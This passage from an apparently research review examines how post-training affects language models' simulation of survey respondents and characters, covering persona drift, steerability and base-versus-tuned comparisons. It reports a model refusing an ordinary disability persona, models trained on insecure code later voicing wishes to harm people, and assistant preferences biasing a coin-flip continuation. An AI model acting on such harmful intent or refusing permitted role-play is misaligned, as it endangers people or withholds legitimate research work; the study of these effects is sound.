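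A second model judged how fully each reply expressed the role. One category covered replies that showed some of the character's attributes but still identified the speaker as an AI. For each character, the researchers dropped replies with no role-playing and averaged the activations over the rest, which gave a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these points varied most.

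The first direction ran from bards, ghosts and hermits at one end to consultants, reviewers and evaluators at the other. It ordered the characters similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' ordinary replies, given without a role, lay 3 per cent of the range from the consultants' end. On the next nine directions, they lay nearer the middle. Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activations for ordinary replies minus the average for fully played characters.

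The traits closest to the default varied by model, but included calm, methodical, patient and diplomatic. The furthest included petty, sarcastic, flippant and impulsive. Any real population has many people with the second set of traits, so a simulation that stays near the default tends to under-represent them.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations while the models generated text, a technique called *steering*. They used 50 roles near the assistant's end, which the models usually adopted while still identifying as an AI. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant changed what characters recommended. For example, a character prompted to promote eco-extremism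 proposed boycotts instead of vandalism.

Steering a model away from the assistant character does not necessarily make it respond like an ordinary person. Qwen's answers tended to describe an invented human life, but Gemma's more often described a non-human identity. With stronger steering, the models' writing became mystical or theatrical. The role-play test used questions such as "Who are you?", so it measured the identity given in the answers, not whether a steered model playing an economist would produce opinions that match a real economist's.

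The axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues passed the tuned Gemma's role-played replies through its base version, they found nearly the same directions as in the tuned model. They also steered base versions of Gemma and Llama with the tuned models' axes and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and away from religious callings.

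These tests do not prove that the axis comes from human writing alone. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent base models such as Llama may have trained on other language models' outputs. A base model could therefore have learned about AI assistants before its own post-training.

### Whether post-training only selects a character

Lu and colleagues' results support what Marks and colleagues call the *persona selection model*. On this account, base training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, while leaving the simulator largely intact. The idea builds on work such as Shanahan and colleagues' account of role-play, and Marks and colleagues do not claim to have originated it.

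Some of their evidence comes from cases where narrow training changes a model's behavior more broadly. Models trained to write insecure code have gone on to express a wish to harm people, although nothing in the training examples mentioned this. The result makes sense if training on insecure code makes the model more likely to act as a malicious character. That explanation also accounts for why the effect disappears when the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, because writing it is then no longer a sign of malice.

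When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, it continued the text as part of a data file from a programming notebook, much as a base model might, instead of writing the poem. This suggests that a tuned model can still produce voices other than the assistant's in a context that suits them.

In a coin-flip test, Marks and colleagues wrote a human's turn in which the speaker promises to give the assistant a probability problem if the coin lands heads, and to ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The text breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The pattern held across many versions of the test, including ones that swapped heads and tails. The base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent.

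The assistant's preferences affected the text here even though it was not the speaker. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations, including leakage, the possibility that the network itself has acquired preferences like the assistant's, and the possibility that it has learned to predict stories that turn out as the assistant would like. They also cite studies that found some internal features only in post-trained models, although in one study these made up less than 1 per cent of the total. They are unsure how complete the persona selection model is.

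The coin test matters for simulated users because they also speak in the human's turn. If post-training only selected a character for the assistant's turn, moving the simulated person into the human's turn would avoid the problem. The test suggests that this may not be enough, but it measured a preferred event, not whether the human speaker had taken on the assistant's manner.

### Returning to the default

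Lu and colleagues use *persona drift* to mean a model's movement away from the assistant when it has no persona prompt. Emotional conversations and philosophical discussions of AI caused this drift, while coding and other practical tasks kept models near their default. The latest user message alone predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position on the axis.

In simulations, drift from the persona back to the assistant is the bigger problem. If the latest message affects this drift as much as it affects drift away from the assistant, a questionnaire may be a poor way to keep a model in persona, because a request to choose one of four options resembles a practical task.

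Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested seven tuned models as eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the office manager Michael Scott. Each dialogue ran for more than 100 exchanges, and the researchers asked the model test questions after ten different lengths of dialogue. As the dialogues grew longer, the characters' personality scores moved away from their intended values and towards those of the same model without a persona. The number of word patterns that distinguished a persona's answers from the model's default answers fell by 41 per cent. Personas that approach the same default should also become more alike, although the study did not measure the distance between them.

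Models drifted out of character faster when users asked for the kind of help an assistant gives, such as recipes and travel plans, than when users interviewed the characters about themselves. Larger models stayed in character better, but they still drifted.

These dialogues were longer than 99.99 per cent of the real conversations in WildChat, but drift can begin much sooner. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Llama 2 70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds.

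More recent models also drift from their assigned personas. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Four models rated the student's symptoms after every four messages, on a scale from 0 to 54. Over 28 messages, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

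The student may have become more like the methodical, patient assistant, or the conversation may have moved to subjects that gave the student fewer chances to show symptoms. The study had no human baseline to distinguish these explanations. Repeating the full persona description during the conversation slowed the later decline by 35 to 38 per cent, which suggests that the description's fading influence partly caused it.

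*ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role-play in simulated story worlds, found much less drift. When models were given persona descriptions, their average scores for character traits ended within five points out of 100 of where they started. This may be because *ANIMASK* scored interviews with the characters, whereas Leins and colleagues rated ordinary conversation. They cite earlier work in which models still answered direct questions in character after their spontaneous behaviour had drifted. A researcher who checks a persona only by asking about it could therefore miss the drift.

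Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, found the reverse in Paul, a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Because of a software fault, the agent received Paul's persona description only at the start of a session. It still had the conversation history, but after some automated status checks it began to refer to Paul as someone else. In a reconstruction, this or a related failure occurred in 37 of 40 sessions without the description and in none of 20 sessions that supplied it every time.

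Some agents then seemed to recover, but only one of 18 that had resumed normal conversation still identified itself primarily as Paul when asked who was speaking, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the description. When a rich conversation with a person replaced the status checks, none of 20 agents lost the persona, so the conversation history was sometimes enough to sustain it. The trained default may not explain the whole reversion, because the agent software's own long system prompt was still in place.

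### Leakage, thin prompts and stereotypes

An unrealistic persona is not proof of leakage. The prompt may say too little about the person, or the model may have learned a stereotype from its base training. In an invented example, 60 per cent of nurses and 30 per cent of delivery drivers want to keep the bus lanes, as does half of the public. With no persona, the assistant favours keeping them 90 per cent of the time. Each problem would distort the simulated answers differently:

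| Source of the answers | Nurses in favour | Drivers in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 30% |
| Thin prompt: both groups move towards the public average | 55% | 40% |
| Stereotype: the groups move apart | 80% | 10% |
| Leakage: both groups move towards the assistant's answer | 75% | 60% |

The best way to distinguish these explanations is to give a base model and its tuned version the same persona descriptions in the same format, and also record the tuned model's answers with no persona. A thin prompt or a stereotype from base training should affect both versions. Leakage of the assistant's character should appear only after tuning, and it should pull different personas towards the tuned model's default answers. The comparison with the default answers is necessary because tuning can also exaggerate a mild stereotype by making the most common answer more common.

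Leakage does not seem to be the main cause of distorted differences between groups on survey questions. Leakage should shrink these differences, but in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, tuned models exaggerated them, as stereotypes do. Base models understated them, as would be expected when a prompt gives little detail.

The case for leakage is stronger for manner and personality. Pagan and colleagues found that adding descriptions of the users did not make replies more realistic, which suggests that the problem was not merely a lack of information. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' dialogues, the persona description and the model's stereotypes did not change during the conversation, so neither explains why personality scores moved towards the default. However, the study included no base models, so its results don't show whether they would lose a persona in the same way.

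Researchers can also hold the learned stereotypes constant by comparing two kinds of character within one tuned model. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compared personas that a model played in a chat with characters in stories it wrote. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can try to interpret. Features linked to the assistant's traits and identity were active during role-play but absent for story characters. Steering the trait features changed the role-played personas but not the story characters. A researcher could apply the same comparison to opinions by having a tuned model answer the survey as the nurse in a chat, then write a story in which the same nurse takes it.

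## Viewpoints that tuned models fail to represent

A survey of the public has to include people whose opinions an assistant would avoid voicing. Some respondents distrust a minority, believe the moon landings were staged or think mothers should stay at home. Whether a model can simulate them depends on its *steerability*, which is how far a persona prompt moves its answers towards the views of the person described.

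Suppose a model is asked to play a 60-year-old man who thinks mothers should not have jobs. It may refuse the role. It may soften his view, so that he prefers traditional families but adds that every couple should decide for themselves. Or it may turn him into a caricature who blames working mothers for every social problem.

Refusals make a view look rarer than it is. If 10 per cent of the population holds a view and the model refuses to play half of the personas who hold it, the view's share of completed interviews falls to 5.3 per cent (5 of 95). Softening moves these personas' answers towards the approved one, and caricature exaggerates how much people with the view differ from their neighbours.

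Refusals are the easiest failure to notice, but they now seem rare on political questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias in two families of models, found that the models almost always answered, so the problem was the political slant of their answers. Models still refuse some personas. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a model, HER-32B, that sometimes declined to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing a policy against stereotyping vulnerable groups. Other refusals involved personas whose traits seemed contradictory.

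### Matching American opinion

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 1,498 Pew questions to measure how well models match the US public and 60 groups within it. They read each model's token probabilities for the answers, leaving out the option to refuse, and scored the match on each question as

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the group's, and N is the number of options. The average over all questions runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. For example, if everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

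The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, some base and some tuned on human feedback. The table shows two pairs, which answered without a persona prompt.

| Group | davinci, base | text-davinci-003, tuned | j1-grande, base | j1-grande-v2-beta, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
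| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

OpenAI's tuned model, text-davinci-003, matched every group worse than davinci did. Narrowing alone could cause a general decline, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer is a poor match for any group whose members disagree. The narrowing was extreme in text-davinci-003, which gave Joe Biden more than 99 per cent approval. But its score fell by 0.11 for the very conservative and only 0.05 for liberals, which suggests that tuning also moved its most common answers to the left. The AI21 pair shows a much smaller shift in the same direction. In OpenAI's smallest pair, ada and text-ada-001, scores fell by about the same amount for every ideological group, so the shift does not always happen.

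These comparisons do not cleanly isolate the effect of tuning, because neither company had fully described its training and j1-grande may already have had some instruction tuning. The labels "liberal" and "conservative" also describe averages across topics, and even text-davinci-003 gave conservative answers about religion.

When Santurkar and colleagues told the models which group to answer for, most models' answers moved only modestly closer to that group's, and the groups that had been poorly represented remained so. Every model, including the base models, represented people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly, so post-training cannot be the only cause.

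### Unlikely combinations of traits

Santurkar and colleagues' prompts named a group and left the model to infer its opinions. The prompts in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) also stated an opinion. Each persona combined a demographic trait (liberal or conservative, Black or white, male or female) with a stance from a Pew survey. The paper calls a persona *incongruous* if the trait makes the stance less likely, as with a liberal who supports higher military spending. Such people are common. In the US, 44.5 per cent of people who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

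Seven tuned models were asked to write statements that an assigned persona would agree with and other people would dispute. They produced 105,000 statements covering 60 stances. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the persona's stance or the opposite one, and its judgments closely matched those of human judges on a sample of 1,200 statements. The steerability score is the percentage of statements that supported the persona's stance.

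On average, the score was 9.7 percentage points lower for incongruous personas than for congruous ones. The gap was 16.6 points for politics, 7.9 for race and 4.7 for gender. In the failures, the model sometimes wrote in favour of the group's usual view even though the prompt stated the opposite. Adding a trait that fitted the stance barely changed the score compared with giving the stance alone, so the gap comes from the traits that did not fit.

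The table shows the scores for political personas, along with semantic diversity averaged over all the multi-trait personas.

| Model | Last training stage | Congruous | Incongruous | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | Instruction tuning | 90.0% | 63.8% | 0.522 |
| Tulu 2 7B | DPO | 93.5% | 69.5% | 0.431 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | RLHF | 93.4% | 78.7% | 0.353 |
| Tulu 2 70B | Instruction tuning | 86.3% | 75.6% | 0.535 |
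| Tulu 2 70B | DPO | 90.6% | 81.5% | 0.478 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | RLHF | 94.1% | 78.5% | 0.415 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not comparable | 100.0% | 83.5% | 0.186 |

Preference training improved steerability. Across all the stances, the Llama-based models averaged 81.1 per cent after instruction tuning alone, 87.8 per cent with DPO and 90.3 per cent with RLHF. The RLHF models gained most on stances typical of liberals and women. Preference training also made the portrayals more alike. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most steerable model and by far the least varied. It would reliably portray a liberal in favour of military spending, for example, but repeated portrayals would give much the same reasons.

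The study tested no base models, so it shows what preference training does to an instruction-tuned model but not how a base model would compare. Only the Tulu pairs hold the base model and developer constant, and Llama 2 Chat was trained on different data. The score measures which side a statement takes, so a statement can score well even if no real liberal would word it that way. Asking for statements that other people would dispute probably encouraged stock arguments.

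Models' default opinions were a poor guide to their steerability. When Liu and colleagues asked each model the original survey questions, the stance it preferred was the easier one to steer it towards only 51.5 per cent of the time. A developer therefore cannot find the views a model will portray badly just by polling it.

### Groups whose opinions the model has to infer

Tuned models seem to adopt an opinion stated in the prompt more readily than they infer one from a person's demographic group. The rewards used in preference training may contribute to this. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested whether describing a person's demographic group changed which survey answers reward models favoured, and found almost no significant effects. Training on such rewards would favour the same opinions regardless of whom the model was simulating.

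Newer models are easier to steer in some respects. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, larger models moved further across a political map when given a persona, most clearly in Google's Gemma family. Longer persona descriptions also moved the larger models to more extreme economic positions, but did not have this effect on models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Both model families in the study still moved more easily in some directions than in others. Answers for extreme personas, such as a Marxist, varied less across prompts. *Navigating the digital spectrum* treats this as stability, but a pollster might consider it a defect because real Marxists disagree with one another.

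Political labels are an easy case because people write about them so much. *DOCKET* (2026) tested whether models could write the comments that different groups submit on proposed US regulations. Telling a model which group to speak for had very little effect. People concentrated on a few provisions of a rule, while the models spread their claims almost evenly across all of them, and the models agreed most with government and industry. To simulate comments on a housing rule, a model has to predict which clauses a tenants' group and a landlord would each choose to complain about, as well as how their opinions on rent might differ in a survey.

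### Selfish and deceitful characters

Researchers can measure softening with fictional characters, because the source shows how each character ought to behave. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each prompt gave the character's profile and a scene. Scores started at 5, and a judge model deducted points for speech, thoughts and actions that did not fit the character's traits, with larger deductions for more severe mismatches. Longer dialogues earned a small bonus.

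The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, who put their own interests first. For simulating people, this drop matters more than the further drop for villains, because a survey will reach many selfish respondents and few villains. Having the models reason first did not help, nor did changing the prompt from the third person to the first.

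Hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness brought the largest average penalties of the villains' negative traits, all slightly above 3.5. The models often replaced scheming with open aggression. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to get into a rival's tower. In Claude Opus 4.1's version, she called him an "arrogant fool" and he threatened to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a quiet contest of hints and provocations. A researcher who checked only that simulated villains were hostile enough would miss this error.

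Yi and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training, which they suggest penalizes deceptive language more than general aggression. Their evidence is indirect, since they tested no base models. They point to the low scores of Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, but Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3 scored lower than every Claude model. The results by trait are also mixed. Villains described as loyal had an average penalty of 3.74, compared with 3.33 for those described as cruel. Deceit may also be hard to write regardless of safety training, because the writer must track what each character knows.

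Models can also make simulated survey respondents' views more socially acceptable. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) describes earlier research in which models, like people, gave more socially approved answers when the context suggested that someone was judging them. Hu and colleagues' SIMBENCH covers less approved attitudes among ordinary respondents, with questionnaires on Machiavellianism and belief in conspiracies.

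### Differences between groups

In current surveys, there is clearer evidence that models caricature groups than that they soften groups' views. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that digital twins tested by the Pew Research Center estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also produced the near-universal answers and exaggerated group differences described earlier.

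Overall results can hide errors of this kind. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that its twins missed Donald Trump's approval rating by about four points overall, but that the average error for Black and Hispanic respondents was about 15 points. Verasight is a survey firm with a commercial interest in human respondents, but its results are consistent with Pew's.

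*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) measured how much people's traits explain the variation in their answers. In the US General Social Survey, political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but among simulated respondents they explained 60 to 69 per cent. For confidence in banks, the figure was about 1.5 per cent among people and up to 67 per cent among simulated respondents.

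A model can produce such a large increase by reducing the variation within each group, even if it gets the groups' averages right. Suppose liberals average 4.5 and conservatives 3.5 on a seven-point scale, the groups are equally large, and answers within each have a standard deviation of 1.5. Politics then explains 0.25 / (0.25 + 1.5²), or 10 per cent, of the variation. If a model keeps the same averages but shrinks the standard deviation within each group to 0.4, politics explains 61 per cent. A model can therefore caricature liberals by repeating one answer for all of them. Hou and Wang cite a study of open-ended answers in which prompting a model with an identity reduced the variety of answers within that group.

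Models understate some differences between groups. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked four models how appropriate people in 90 societies would consider various kinds of behaviour. Every model estimated less variation between societies than a survey had measured. When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was the second closest match. The answers were not especially close to Americans' actual survey responses.

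Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models on ten US and Canadian surveys. The models played groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Depending on the topic, they compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions about lived experience, such as access to services, they erased differences that the surveys had found.

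Overall, the models predicted each group's answers less accurately than using the survey's average answer for every group would have. This can happen even when a model correctly predicts which way groups differ. If 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another support a policy, predicting the average of 50 per cent for both is off by 5 points for each group. A model that predicts 70 and 30 per cent gets the direction right but is off by 15 points for each.

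The overall average is easier for models to beat where groups disagree. Bang and colleagues compared the two on 113 recent poll questions, broken down by party. Using the overall result as the prediction for each party was as accurate as asking 11 of its members. Without access to that result, the GPT and Claude models were as accurate as asking between 8 and 35 members, so some of them beat the average. When the prompt included the overall result, the range rose to between 24 and 128 members. The models' predictions evidently reflected some of the differences between parties, even when they were wrong about the general level of support. The average also comes from a survey of real people, so a company trying to avoid the cost of a survey would not have it.

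### Which errors come from post-training

Neither Pew nor Ratto compared base models with their tuned versions. Their results show how badly a simulation can misrepresent a group in practice, but not how much of the error comes from post-training.

Other evidence suggests these distortions have different causes. Tuning probably causes much of the exaggeration of differences, since the base models in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study did not show it. The models in Ratto's study were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. This lower accuracy could begin in base training if those groups wrote less of the text. However, the models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Shared training text would not explain this, so developers' choices of data or post-training probably matter too.

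Both stages may contribute to how badly models represent Republicans. In 2023, davinci matched conservatives about as well as liberals before tuning and worse afterwards, but davinci is too old to show why current models do badly.

### Reasons to limit steerability

Some of these failures are deliberate or follow from deliberate choices. A model that can voice any prejudice can also write abuse for someone who wants to harass a minority. Liu and colleagues cite two studies in which assigning a persona made models significantly more toxic, and they warn that highly steerable models could help people produce misinformation or targeted persuasion. Santurkar and colleagues say steerability could deepen polarization by giving users an echo chamber, and they do not think every model should aim to match racist views.

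Stereotyping is a separate reason for a model to refuse. If a model knows little about people with an intellectual disability, it will probably stereotype them, and refusing may do less harm than presenting the stereotype as data. Ratto's results strengthen this argument, because the groups the models got most wrong were disadvantaged and could suffer if a government or employer relied on the answers.

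Restricting the views that a model expresses makes it less useful for research on the attitudes being suppressed. If 20 per cent of people hold a prejudice but only 2 per cent of simulated people do, a campaign that would halve the prejudice in reality would have few simulated people to persuade. Simulated extremists who are merely rude would be poor practice for someone learning to recognise recruitment, which depends on charm and deceit. A simulated town meeting in which every opponent of a new mosque is polite and persuadable would give planners false confidence.

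Current language models are weak at predicting racial attitudes. *Survey Transfer Learning* (2025) used one to predict whether people agreed with a statement that measures racial resentment. The model was right 62 per cent of the time, while the reported error rates imply that always answering "agree" would have been right about 53 per cent of the time. It correctly identified 68 per cent of the people who agreed and 56 per cent of those who disagreed. The test included no base model, so the errors could come from safety training or from the difficulty of predicting such attitudes from a short description of a person. Researchers can count refusals, but they need answers from real people to tell a softened answer from one that accurately represents a tolerant person.

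## Base and tuned models compared across many experiments

Two large studies have compared base and tuned models across many experiments, and their main results seem to conflict. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that base models predicted people better than their tuned versions did in almost every comparison. In Hu and colleagues' SIMBENCH, the 16 top-ranked models were all tuned. The researchers asked the models for different things, which explains much of the conflict.

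### Predicting a participant's next response

Binz and colleagues assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, every trial and every response. The experiments include gambles, economic games, memory tests and judgments about language.

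In one of them, participants pressed E if a word existed and R if it did not. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but also rejected "seaplane". A model reads the transcript up to each response and assigns a probability to the participant's actual response. Its score is the average negative log-likelihood, so lower is better. A model that gave the "seaplane" mistake a 20 per cent chance scores 1.6 on that response, compared with 4.6 for one that gave it a 1 per cent chance.

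Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. For each experiment, they measured the gap between a base model and its tuned version with *Cohen's d*, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, predictions worsened by 0.11 after instruction tuning, 0.14 after training for reasoning and 0.07 after training to handle images.

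The main results come from plain transcripts without chat markers. Adding the markers made the tuned models' predictions worse, especially in the Qwen3 family, so leaving them out did not put those models at a disadvantage.

The loss from instruction tuning also grew from one generation of Qwen to the next. It averaged 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period. However, the trend comes from a single developer, and the latest Qwen generations have no large base models to compare. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B, an older model, was the best predictor of all.

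### How large the losses are

These losses are all below a d of 0.2, which is conventionally considered small. If both models' scores followed bell curves with the same spread, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the base model beat a random score from the tuned model about 53 per cent of the time. For the Qwen3.5 gap of 0.16, it would be about 55 per cent.

These percentages make the effect look less dependable than it is. Some participants, such as a person who presses the same key throughout, are easy for any model to predict, and others are hard. This variation increases the spread, which lowers d even if tuning makes the prediction slightly worse for every participant. The effect had the same direction in nearly every model family and size, which is better evidence for it than the value of d.

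The losses from post-training are roughly a quarter to a half as large as the gain from specialised training. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of such transcripts, improved on its base model by 0.28 on experiments it had not seen. A researcher who can run either version of a model can get a modest improvement without further training by choosing the base version.

The harm from post-training also varied by field and was greatest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture the shortcuts people use when they reason, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. These figures don't measure how often the loss would change a study's conclusion. A small loss in likelihood might leave the difference between two experimental conditions intact, or it might come mostly from the few responses the study is about.

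### More than narrower answers

Log-likelihood penalizes confident errors, so the narrower distributions of tuned models could produce losses like these on their own. To test this, Binz and colleagues also measured accuracy, which is how often the model's most likely response matched the participant's. If tuning only turned a 60/40 split into 90/10, accuracy would stay the same because the most likely response would not change.

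Accuracy also fell in every family on the experiments with a fixed set of choices. Tuning must therefore have changed which response some models gave the highest probability, as well as how high that probability was. Narrowing cannot be the only cause, but this result does not show how much of the loss it explains. Raising each tuned model's temperature until its predictions fit the data best would give an estimate, because simple overconfidence could not explain any loss that remained.

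### Details about the participant

Psych-201 records facts about many participants, such as age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers. Binz and colleagues put these before the transcript as a short interview, with questions such as "What is your age?" and the participant's answers. The effect of adding this interview on prediction ranged from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.02. It stayed close to zero even in experiments on how behaviour changes with age, where knowing a participant's age should help.

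This is a serious problem for researchers who hope to make a general model simulate a particular person by giving it a demographic description. But the test may understate the value of such descriptions in other settings, because the model already had a record of everything the participant had done so far in the session. Twenty choices between gambles are better evidence of someone's attitude to risk than age and nationality are. A model answering a survey as a new person has no such record, so a description could help it more.

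### Estimating a group's answers

SIMBENCH tests whether a model can predict how a whole group answers a question. Its 20 datasets cover opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires and factual quizzes, with participants from more than 130 countries. The prompt describes the group, such as workers on an American online platform, and asks one multiple-choice question with no history.

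The score compares the model's total variation distance (TVD) from the human answers with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, uniform))

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a uniform guess scores 0. In the bus lane example, where people split 60/30/10 and the model 90/8/2, the model's TVD is 0.30. A uniform guess has a TVD of

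½ (|0.60 − 0.33| + |0.30 − 0.33| + |0.10 − 0.33|) = 0.27

The model's score is therefore 100 × (1 − 0.30/0.267), or −12.5. It ranked all three answers correctly but still did worse than a uniform guess. If the people had split 90/8/2 and the model 60/30/10, the TVD would again be 0.30, but the score would be 47, because a uniform guess is less accurate when most people agree. For the published scores, Hu and colleagues divide by the average TVD of a uniform guess across the whole dataset, because dividing by each question's own value would mean dividing by zero when people split evenly.

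The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, which corresponds to an average TVD of 0.19. The best base model, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, scored 15.9. Ten models did worse than a uniform guess. The table compares base models with their tuned versions.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
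| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |

Tuning helped the large models and hurt the small ones, probably because the tuned models had to state a percentage for each option, which requires knowing something about the group and expressing it as numbers. Across eight models, SIMBENCH scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, but at only 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. Asking models to reason at length before answering made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score went from 40.8 to 39.5, and the score of o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, went from 27.8 to 29.0.

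In OLMo-2, preference training with DPO improved this skill in the two larger models, raising the 32B model's score from 11.3 to 19.8 and the 13B model's from −20.5 to 9.4, but it lowered the 7B model's score from −11.4 to −19.6. In Jang and colleagues' tests, DPO made OLMo-2 worse at sampling from a distribution. The same training can therefore make a model worse at acting as a varied population while making it better at describing one.

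### Where people agree and where they do not

Hu and colleagues then sorted the questions by how much people disagreed. They used normalized entropy, which is response entropy divided by its maximum, so that 0 means everyone gave the same answer and 1 means an even split. Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at about 0.8, beyond which the base models did better. The 60/30/10 split on bus lanes, a fairly ordinary disagreement, has a normalized entropy of 0.82, which is enough to cancel the advantage of tuning.

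The correlation between disagreement, measured as entropy, and the benefit of tuning was −0.94. It is this strong partly because Hu and colleagues averaged the results within bands of similar questions, which removes most of the variation between individual questions. Entropy is a much weaker guide to whether tuning will help on a single question.

The base models' success on divided questions may also overstate their skill at representing disagreement. A model that gives every option a similar probability will be nearly right whenever people split evenly, even if it has no information about what people think. Several base models, including Llama 3.1 70B at 1.2, scored close to zero overall, about the same as a uniform guess. Checking whether the base models ranked the options in the right order would help distinguish skill from uniform guessing.

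A *mediation analysis* tries to separate the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the rest. Hu and colleagues used one to estimate how much of tuning's effect came from the loss of entropy in the models' answers. On average, tuning lowered normalized entropy by 0.11, and a one-unit increase in entropy was associated with a score 15.6 points higher. The lost entropy therefore accounted for a drop of 1.74 points (calculated before rounding). At equal entropy, tuned models scored 6.46 points higher than base models, so the net effect of tuning was a gain of 4.72 points.

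Hu and colleagues attribute the 6.46 points to better instruction following, but the figure also includes the benefit of asking only the tuned models for percentages. When they read the tuned models' token probabilities instead, scores dropped sharply for every model they checked, often to far below zero. The prompt may also have added to the difference, because it gave the base models instructions and the line "You are a group of individuals", a format better suited to assistants. The 6.46 points therefore compare tuned models used in the way that suits them best with base models used in a plausible way that may not be the best one.

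### Groups and disapproved traits

Five leading models scored between 1.3 and 4.6 points lower when the prompt specified a group instead of the general population. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they were, at 9.9 points, and smallest for men and women, at 1.2. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, so the typical drop is probably smaller.

The leading models did best on ordinary opinion surveys and worse on moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. They did extremely badly on questionnaires about Machiavellianism and conspiracy beliefs and on ratings of how funny jokes are, often scoring worse than a uniform guess. Hu and colleagues suggest that training against disapproved attitudes also prevents models from simulating people who hold them.

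Their results only partly support this explanation. The breakdown by dataset covers five tuned models and no base models, so it cannot show that tuning caused the failures. Nobody disapproves of finding a joke funny, so the failures on joke ratings must have another cause, such as the difficulty of predicting humour. GPT-4.1 also scored 61.9, far above its average, on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, an attitude assistants do not usually express.

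### Newer models

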